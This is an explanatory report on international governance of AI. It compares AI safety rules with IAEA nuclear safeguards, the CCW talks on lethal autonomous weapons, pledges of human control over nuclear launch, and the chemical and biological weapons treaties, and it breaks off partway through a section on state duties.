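# How AI safety rules connect with arms control, technical standards and scientific cooperation between states

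## Three ways states govern technology together

AI safety rules are the laws, standards and company commitments that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of them cover only the firms in one country's market or the company that made the commitment. Harm can still cross borders, because people in one country can use or copy a model that a company in another country trained. States faced the same problem with earlier technologies and have three established ways of dealing with it: limiting weapons by agreement, agreeing on technical standards, and sharing science.

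Arms control means that states agree to limits on developing, holding or using weapons. Diplomats and defence officials negotiate either a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or a political declaration, which is not legally binding. Enforcement is weak because no police force can make a state disarm. Treaties instead rely on inspections where the parties have accepted them, on each state's fear that others will abandon the treaty if it does, and occasionally on sanctions from the United Nations Security Council.

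A technical standard is a published specification of how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Engineers from companies, laboratories and public agencies write most standards in committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it gains force when a law or contract refers to it, as the European Union's AI Act does. A regulator, customer or court then enforces it.

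Scientific cooperation ranges from joint laboratories such as CERN, the European centre for particle physics, to joint assessments such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Through it, researchers and the agencies that fund them produce data, methods and shared findings. Hardly any of this is binding, and a government that ignores an IPCC report pays no fine. Its influence is indirect: it helps negotiators agree on how to measure something, without which they can hardly agree to limit it.

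### AI safety rules today

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some authors reserve the term for models whose capabilities could endanger public safety. Training compute is one rough way to identify such models. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Frontier models are also dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or harmful uses, often with no change to the model.

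The EU, China and some US states have binding AI rules, but these rules are not commitments between countries. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, sets stricter duties for riskier uses and backs them with fines, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). The United States has no comparable federal law, but some of its states have passed their own. California's 2025 act requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. These frameworks, which began as voluntary documents, name the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model shows them. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and laws like California's only partly limit that freedom. China has had binding rules on generative AI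 since August 2023, though the Carnegie Endowment judged that their main purpose was to control information.

Separate bodies now handle arms control, technical standards and scientific cooperation, but states can link them in three ways. One body can borrow another's definition or test, so that treaty negotiators don't have to write measurement methods themselves. Scientific work can provide evidence that a rule can be applied, for example by showing that a test identifies dangerous cases and passes harmless ones. Trade or export rules can supply a penalty, since a state may care much more about losing a supplier than about a diplomatic rebuke.

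### Nuclear safeguards: the three links in one system

Nuclear safeguards combine arms control, technical standards and scientific cooperation. They are technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Madden, who evaluates safeguards at the agency, writes in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* that they apply in 192 states.

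Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), an arms control treaty of 1968, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. At the end of 2024, only three of these parties had yet to bring one into force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Agreements with Guinea and Somalia took effect in 2026. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

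The agency's method resembles a financial audit. A state divides its nuclear plants into accounting areas and reports what each one holds, receives and ships. For each area and period, inspectors then work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because every term is measured with some error. Suppose a hypothetical plant handles 1,000 kilograms in a year and the error on the whole balance is 1 per cent. A gap of 10 kilograms then proves nothing, since it is no bigger than the error. If the error were 0.1 per cent, the same gap would be ten times the error and would need explaining. The smallest theft that can be detected under the treaty therefore depends on the quality of weighing and chemical analysis, which the treaty does not regulate.

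Nuclear safeguards also draw on technical standards. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) records that the model text for safeguards agreements requires a state's measurement system to conform to "the latest international standards" or match them in quality. Because of the word "latest", the requirement rises as instruments improve, without any state having to renegotiate its agreement.

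The target values in that report's title are the agency's figures for the measurement errors that an ordinary plant laboratory or an inspector in the field should be able to achieve. European specialists drew up a first list in 1979, and the IAEA issued the first international set in 1993. To revise the values, analysts use a database covering more than 30 years to compare plant operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same material, and estimate how much of the disagreement is random and how much is systematic. Experts from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review the estimates and settle the final figures by consensus. The values are not binding, but an operator and an inspector who disagree can both check their work against them. Standards committees work in still more detail. *Nuclear fuel technology*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, ASN, covers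 the preparation of reference materials precise enough for measuring plutonium and uranium under safeguards.

An audit of declared material cannot reveal a plant that a state never declared. Scientific work closed part of that gap in the 1990s, when inspectors began to take environmental samples. Nuclear processes leave uranium particles in a site's dust, and the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes these particles as evidence of past as well as current activity. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* explains the procedure. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing, so that analysts can discount any particles they brought with them. They then wipe surfaces with cotton cloths 10 centimetres square, working in pairs in which one person handles the used swipes and the other the equipment. The laboratory relabels each sample to hide its origin and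 screens it for radioactivity, and analysts then assign it to at least two laboratories. Some dissolve the whole swipe to measure how much uranium and plutonium it holds, which takes three to four weeks. Others examine single particles, which takes a few days and can reveal different materials and processes on the same swipe. The methods detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

The anonymous labels and the second laboratory matter as much as the instruments, because an accused state has good reason to call the analyst biased. In 2021, Wagman reports, 16 laboratories outside the IAEA analysed about 80 per cent of more than 470 environmental samples. They belong to a network whose members the IAEA must first qualify. The network has 26 laboratories in 14 countries, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from SRNL, an American member. The research behind the methods is also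 a joint effort, since the agency had no dedicated research budget in 2020 and depended on support programmes from 21 member states, according to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020—2021* (2020).

Inspectors still needed new legal rights to use new methods. An Additional Protocol, which a state accepts on top of its safeguards agreement, gives them more information and wider access. In a statement to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the EU (2026) called the two documents together the current verification standard under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For 2025, the agency could draw its broader conclusion, which covers undeclared as well as declared material, for 75 states, and it was still evaluating another 63 that had both documents in force. To support such conclusions, it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications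 and checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The penalty is restricted trade, which takes two forms. The first is Article III of the treaty, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. This gives a country that wants to buy reactor fuel a commercial reason to admit inspectors. The second is sanctions. Under the agency's statute, its board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, which can then restrict a state's trade. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions.

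This penalty has now stalled in Iran's case. Inspectors had found uranium traces at undeclared sites, and after years without a satisfactory explanation from Iran, the board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The board needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Council. It put the resolution off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion column, and passed it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. A binding Council decision needs nine votes and no veto, and both countries hold a veto, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely. The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, after ten years of suspension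 under a nuclear deal.

Evidence has also run short. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so laboratories have no new dust samples from them to analyse. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency wrote in November 2026 that it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place. Good measurement standards and a qualified laboratory network did not prevent either failure. By June 2025 they had produced traces that supported a finding most of the board accepted, but access and punishment remained political decisions.

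### What made safeguards possible, and why AI may differ

Safeguards work as well as they do because a nuclear weapon needs a scarce material that instruments can measure. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by the IAEA's measure. One weapon therefore takes a little over 40 kilograms of such uranium. A state needs industrial plants to make that much, but inspectors can detect a particle too small to see by swiping a surface. They can use such a trace to decide which sites to ask about, though not to determine how much material a site held.

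AI has no obvious equivalent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same objections recurring: AI is largely software, which is harder to monitor than metal; it changes faster than institutions respond; private companies lead its development, whereas governments led early nuclear work; and states share no view of the danger comparable to the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The target values illustrate the problem of speed, since specialists took 14 years to get from a European list to an international one, for materials whose physics did not change.

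Advanced chips are the nearest counterpart to uranium in AI. They are physical, few firms can make them, and training a frontier model takes a great many, so several proposals in the review, including Baker's, would control them as states control nuclear material. Baker argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early. Hatz also reports the limits of the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. Once a model has been trained, its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can leak or circulate freely, which has no nuclear equivalent. Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but it cannot detect a copied file this way because the original remains. Chip accounting could thus support a limit on training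 new models, but it would do little about existing ones. Whether states would accept even that limit depends on political conditions as well as technical ones, since the nuclear treaty came more than twenty years after Hiroshima.

The institutions differ too. In 2023 the founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The Carnegie Endowment instead expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no single authority above them. Climate policy already works this way, with UN treaties, the IPCC, development funds, city networks and groups of large economies. This arrangement lets willing states start without waiting for a universal treaty and choose different partners for different problems. It also leaves gaps and duplicates work, and a government that dislikes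 one forum can turn to another.

The lack of an overall authority is a practical problem for the three links. In nuclear safeguards, the legal texts refer to one another: the treaty requires an agreement with the IAEA, the agreement requires international measurement standards, and the agency's statute links the agency to the Security Council. In a regime complex, nobody can order a standards committee to write the test that an arms control agreement needs, or order a trade ministry to punish those who fail it, so governments have to negotiate each connection separately. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, compared international efforts in *Global Governance of AI* shortly before the UN set up its scientific panel on AI. It found initiatives on safety standards and technical cooperation, but none on mechanisms for compliance.

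## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command under existing agreements

Governments discuss AI in weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has no inspectors and no link to trade penalties, so it lacks most of what makes nuclear safeguards work. Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced an agreed description of such weapons and a list of possible rules. Some governments have separately promised that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

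Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone does not count if a human makes the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), says that armies are now deploying such systems, for example in Ukraine. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say the systems have been used in a few instances but not rolled out widely.

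### How the Convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions and procedures in its main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols. The existing ones cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Parties can add a protocol for a new weapon without renegotiating the rest, and it binds only the states that accept it. Russia or the United States could therefore remain in the CCW without accepting a protocol on autonomous weapons.

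Either country can also prevent such a protocol, because the Convention's 128 parties work by consensus, which lets any participating state block an outcome. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the Guardian in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, reported that the parties had adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is correct for rules on the use of weapons, since the laser protocol dates from 1995 and the revised rules on mines from 1996. But the parties also adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting.

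Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where diplomats, lawyers and military specialists prepare texts for the parties to decide on. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting).

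### A draft that bans some systems and regulates others

The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft of December 2025, takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second tier permits all other autonomous weapons, subject to conditions.

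Before either tier can apply, states must agree on which weapons it covers. The December draft describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair read out how states should understand the revised wording, according to a United Nations transcript. The description applies to any system capable of these tasks, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. He also distinguished between personnel selecting a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel giving the system a category of targets to find. On this reading, the description covers a drone sent to attack any tank in an area.

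Predictability is the central condition because humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and they cannot comply without some idea of what the weapon will do. The draft therefore asks states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may carry out on its own.

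Those limits matter as much as the system's accuracy. Suppose a drone recognises 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In a stretch of desert with 100 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, it would select about 90 military trucks and probably no civilian ones. On a motorway with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would select about 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. The software is identical in both places, but more than half of its targets on the motorway are civilian, so a test result is informative only for conditions like those of the test.

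Under the draft's testing provisions, states should test and evaluate systems before deployment, including through realistic simulations of the places where they will operate, and train commanders and operators in what a system can and cannot do. States should also reduce both bias in data sets and automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The December draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This means a responsible chain of command, human assessment of the legal obligations, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. It does not mean that a person must approve every shot. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a similar list in paragraph 36 of the later draft.

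To reach consensus in the final week, the chair removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully. He explained, in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the removal and later said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the adopted report still lacked legal reviews for modified systems, limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters, technical characteristics for tests, and practical arrangements for accountability.

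Of the gaps in the December draft, the lack of tests matters most for any link with technical standards. The draft specifies no error rate or test method and refers to no body that could supply them, whereas nuclear safeguards agreements refer to international measurement standards. Two states could test the same drone, apply different thresholds and both report in good faith that its effects are predictable.

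### Whether existing law is enough

Nobody in the talks claims that autonomous weapons are outside the law, but participants disagree about whether the existing rules are sufficient when each state applies them to its own weapons.

States apply existing agreements to autonomous weapons partly through weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers review the weapon while the armed forces study, develop or buy it, based on test results and how commanders intend to use it. They can reject it or approve it with restrictions, such as limits on where units may use it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, although the United States conducts reviews under national policy. No outside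 body sees the results, and states rarely publish them.

Software makes these reviews harder because an update can change how a weapon identifies targets after lawyers have approved it. The December draft would have states review any modification that significantly affects target selection or the weapon's expected effects. France and the United States said in September that this point needed more work.

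Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could make military action less harmful, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked that any rules take account of states' different security situations. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and should not become the basis of a binding instrument. The United States took a position closer to the middle, saying that further work should spell out how existing rules apply and that states should voluntarily exchange information about how they follow them. Its delegate called such exchanges a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that makes another state's conduct easier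 to understand without limiting its weapons.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria argued that without a common text, many different national interpretations would undermine the law. In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, proposed that a binding instrument ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and limit all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A bridge or a house becomes a military objective only through its use or location, which a sensor is less likely to judge correctly.

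Russia's argument is persuasive against much of the September text, because inherently indiscriminate weapons are already illegal and a treaty repeating this would change little on the battlefield. It is less persuasive against the ICRC's proposals. Existing law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants and does not forbid them from letting a machine select the targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule. Existing law also does not settle how large an area a system may operate in, or for how long. The military powers have the most to lose on these points, which helps explain why the group reached consensus on the older principles and left the new ones aside.

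### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties took up the experts' report at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a set of rules. Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had suggested five years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

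Most governments had already backed negotiations in a vote outside the Convention. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Support had barely fallen since 2024, when a much weaker resolution received 166 votes to 3. That resolution only scheduled consultations, because the United States and a few others opposed a negotiating mandate, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reported. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and a majority cannot override objections under the Convention, which works by consensus.

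Russia used that rule on the first morning to stop the conference from adopting an agenda, objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations. Informal consultations replaced the debate and continued into the next day. On the last day, Antena 3 reported, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-party states. The procedural dispute also prevented the parties from reviewing how well states apply the existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters she regretted this.

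Early on Saturday 21 November the parties agreed on a two-year mandate. According to Anews, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference president Julien Thöni said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose a weaker verb. Antena 3 reports the wording as "elaborate by consensus", which means every party keeps its veto over both the content and the legal form. Nakamitsu and Thöni called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

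Accounts differ on who prevented a treaty mandate. Antena 3 described Russia as the leader of the opposition and quoted diplomats who said the American delegates had looked for a way to agree. CNA and Yeni Şafak named both the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. A day before the talks ended, a diplomat quoted in Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) said that only one delegation, which the diplomat did not name, still actively opposed opening negotiations. None of these accounts names Israel as a blocker in Geneva, despite its vote in October.

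These accounts could both be true if the United States was willing to tolerate opening negotiations but would resist a binding result. Antena 3 also counts South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it describes European and NATO states in general as open to a protocol. The consensus rule makes such positions hard to determine, because once one state objects openly, others that dislike a treaty have no need to speak. Russia's obstruction is well documented, but the other parties might not have agreed to a binding text even if Russia had not obstructed it.

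### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty have not yet used Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the other parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, currently 65 states, he convenes a conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, but declaring readiness is easier than voting to override Russia. Article 8 also says that states adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, so opponents could argue that the conference would need consensus too.

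The other option is to negotiate outside the Convention, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area. Norway then started a similar process outside the CCW, which produced a treaty in 2008. Both groups of like-minded states finished within two years because no opponent could block the text.

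The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. Supporters answer that the two bans still removed large stockpiles and made the weapons disreputable among states that had once bought them.

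The precedents apply only in part to autonomous weapons. Officials can count landmines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but autonomy is a function that an existing drone may gain through a software update. The leading developers, whose weapons other states most want to restrain, would probably stay outside a treaty modelled on these precedents. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject to another forum, and South Korea and India also spoke against dividing it between forums.

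A separate treaty could still adopt the description of autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China accepted in September. It could add the ban on targeting people that failed to win consensus, and it would bind the many states that may soon buy such weapons without making them. These are reasonable grounds for preparing a treaty while the two-year mandate runs. The case for abandoning the CCW at once is weaker, because the group still has to define tests and reviews, and the militaries that own the systems know the most about them.

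### Promises about nuclear launch

States have promised to maintain human control over nuclear weapons but have not drafted a treaty on it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. These political statements do not define control or establish a way to verify it.

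The definition matters because a launch decision depends on a chain of systems. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, software and analysts interpret the signals, officers brief the leader, and communication links carry any order to the forces. Specialists call this chain nuclear command, control and communications. A leader may make the final decision alone and still rely on an AI system's warning that missiles are approaching. With only minutes to decide, the leader has little chance to question the warning, so automation bias can affect the decision even when the government fully keeps its promise.

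A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 went well beyond the final decision to launch, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. Their votes show that the nuclear powers would not accept this wording from the Assembly. They do not show a wish to automate launches, since three of these governments had themselves promised human control. On the same day the Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva about military AI more generally, with the United States and Russia again opposed.

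The summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, have also lost the support of the largest military powers as their texts became more specific. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use. China did not endorse the second summit's more detailed document in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

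The leaders of the United States, China and Russia held their first three-way meeting on 19 November 2026, while the Geneva conference was still deadlocked. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they issued a joint declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and pledged to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. Sputnik's summary does not mention AI, though the full declaration might. Antena 3 reported an American statement that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in their own meetings that week. The United States and China also have a separate channel for talks on AI incidents.

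Leaders have their own reasons to keep authority over nuclear weapons, so a promise not to delegate the final decision to AI may require no change in practice. The promise is hard to verify because a state can break it without building, moving or testing anything that a satellite could photograph. The evidence would be in software, operating procedures and officers' training, all within one of a government's most secret systems. Opening that system to foreign inspectors could reveal how to disable it, and even a successful inspection would show only what software was installed that day.

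Conventional autonomous weapons present a milder version of the same problem. Attacks do happen, so investigators can examine wreckage and video, but they can seldom tell from these whether an operator or the drone chose the target. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an attack. The attacking state's records might answer the question, if they exist and nobody has altered them. The December draft asks states to investigate incidents internally but does not oblige them to share the results. Before joining consensus in September, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which are among the first things an outside inspector would ask to see.

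## Chemical and biological weapons bans and the help AI models can give

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, while states have not agreed to such a ban on autonomous weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193. Neither mentions artificial intelligence, but both cover weapons developed with an AI model's help, because they define the banned weapons by their purpose.

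### The general-purpose criterion

The general-purpose criterion bans any chemical or biological agent held for a hostile purpose. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, explains that this applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical. The BWC applies a similar test to microbes and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon containing a pathogen designed with software is as illegal as one containing a natural pathogen.

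When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the nerve agent was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but it was already a chemical weapon under the treaty. The parties added Novichoks to the lists in 2019.

The lists still matter because they largely determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit. The criterion makes a new toxic chemical illegal as a weapon without an amendment, but governments may not have to declare the chemical, and the criterion does not help inspectors find it. AI could widen this gap, since software can propose toxic molecules that are on no list.

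The criterion also covers agents but not advice, so an AI model that could help someone make a weapon is not itself a banned weapon. Both treaties forbid states from assisting others in making such weapons, but neither specifies whether releasing a capable general-purpose model could count as assistance.

### One treaty with inspectors and one without

A government that joins the CWC declares any chemical weapons it holds and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors compare these declarations with what they find on site. A party that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors can start one within 12 hours of notification and that the suspected state cannot refuse. No party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Enforcement also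 has limits. When Syria used chemical weapons after joining, the other parties suspended some of its rights in the OPCW.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a small support office. Its parties exchange information every year, but nobody has the power to check it. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty until defectors exposed it. Negotiators later drafted a protocol with inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about companies' proprietary information. A ban on biological weapons is also harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. Microbes multiply, so a violator doesn't need a large stockpile, and a vaccine plant has much of the same equipment as a weapons plant.

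The OPCW has been able to take up AI earlier because it has permanent staff and scientific advisers. Its then head, Fernando Arias, told experts in Berlin in June 2024 that AI posed a "high risk", according to The National's *Morocco to host talks on worrying prospect of AI chemical weapons* (2024). Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* reports that he also told them the parties must adapt how they implement the treaty.

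A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers then studied the subject and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group concluded that software for planning chemical synthesis and predicting toxicity speeds up legitimate research, but could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design a harmful chemical. Remotely operated automated laboratories rely less on skilled staff, which may change the signs inspectors look for.

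The group also saw uses for AI in the OPCW's own work. Software could extract data from old and new declarations and flag inconsistencies for a human expert to judge. It could also help chemists identify substances from complex measurements and help inspectors plan missions from satellite images. The group wanted independent checks of claims about how well such tools perform, with help from the laboratories the OPCW already uses. It also proposed developing indicators of AI misuse and sharing them with governments.

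Several of these recommendations require data scientists and secure computers. The parties decide on funding at their annual conference, which took up the 2027 work programme and budget when it opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

The BWC's parties are still discussing whether to create the institutions the OPCW already has. In 2022 they set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists its seven topics, which include scientific developments as well as compliance and verification. A science advisory body for the treaty has so far existed only as an exercise. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, simulated one with AI as the test topic, and participants did not try to formulate recommendations. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) describes a halting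 start to the Working Group's ninth session in August 2026, when delegates had difficulty formally approving text they had already accepted in informal talks.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The plan included a meeting with world leaders (The Washington Times, 2025). Trump did not explain what data the system would analyse, who would run it or what would happen if it raised an alarm. The announcement was still notable because Washington had opposed verification for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out.

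Much of the published response has come from analysts. Fluegel argued that the treaty's parties should spend less time on the details of the proposal and use the political opening. David Stiefel, a biodefence official under President Biden, argued in February 2026 that American interest might keep the convention alive, according to Geneva Solutions' *Baerbock tells US to pay up*. The Working Group's difficulties that August suggest the speech did not resolve the older disagreements.

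Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, propose using AI for genomic surveillance, in which software searches genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined the use of AI to monitor laboratory activity, classify goods for export controls and handle the reports that states submit. Genomic surveillance can detect an agent only after someone has collected a sample containing it. Laboratory monitoring could give an earlier warning, but only if governments and companies shared their records.

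False alarms would be a serious problem because violations are rare. If 10 of 20,000 laboratories worked on weapons, a system that caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 209 alarms, 200 of them false. Inspectors could visit the flagged sites under the CWC, but the BWC gives nobody that power.

The general-purpose criterion also makes verification difficult because whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may study a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the genetic data could look the same in both cases. AI might help analysts decide where to ask questions, but people would still need access to staff and records to judge the purpose. The proposal could therefore make a verification body more effective but could not replace it.

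### State duties and company thresholds

Both treaties require governments to control what private people do. Article IV of the BWC obliges each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Article VII of the CWC requires criminal penalties for banned activities. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members to adopt laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring such weapons. None of these texts specifies how governments should deal with an AI model that could help a weapon maker.

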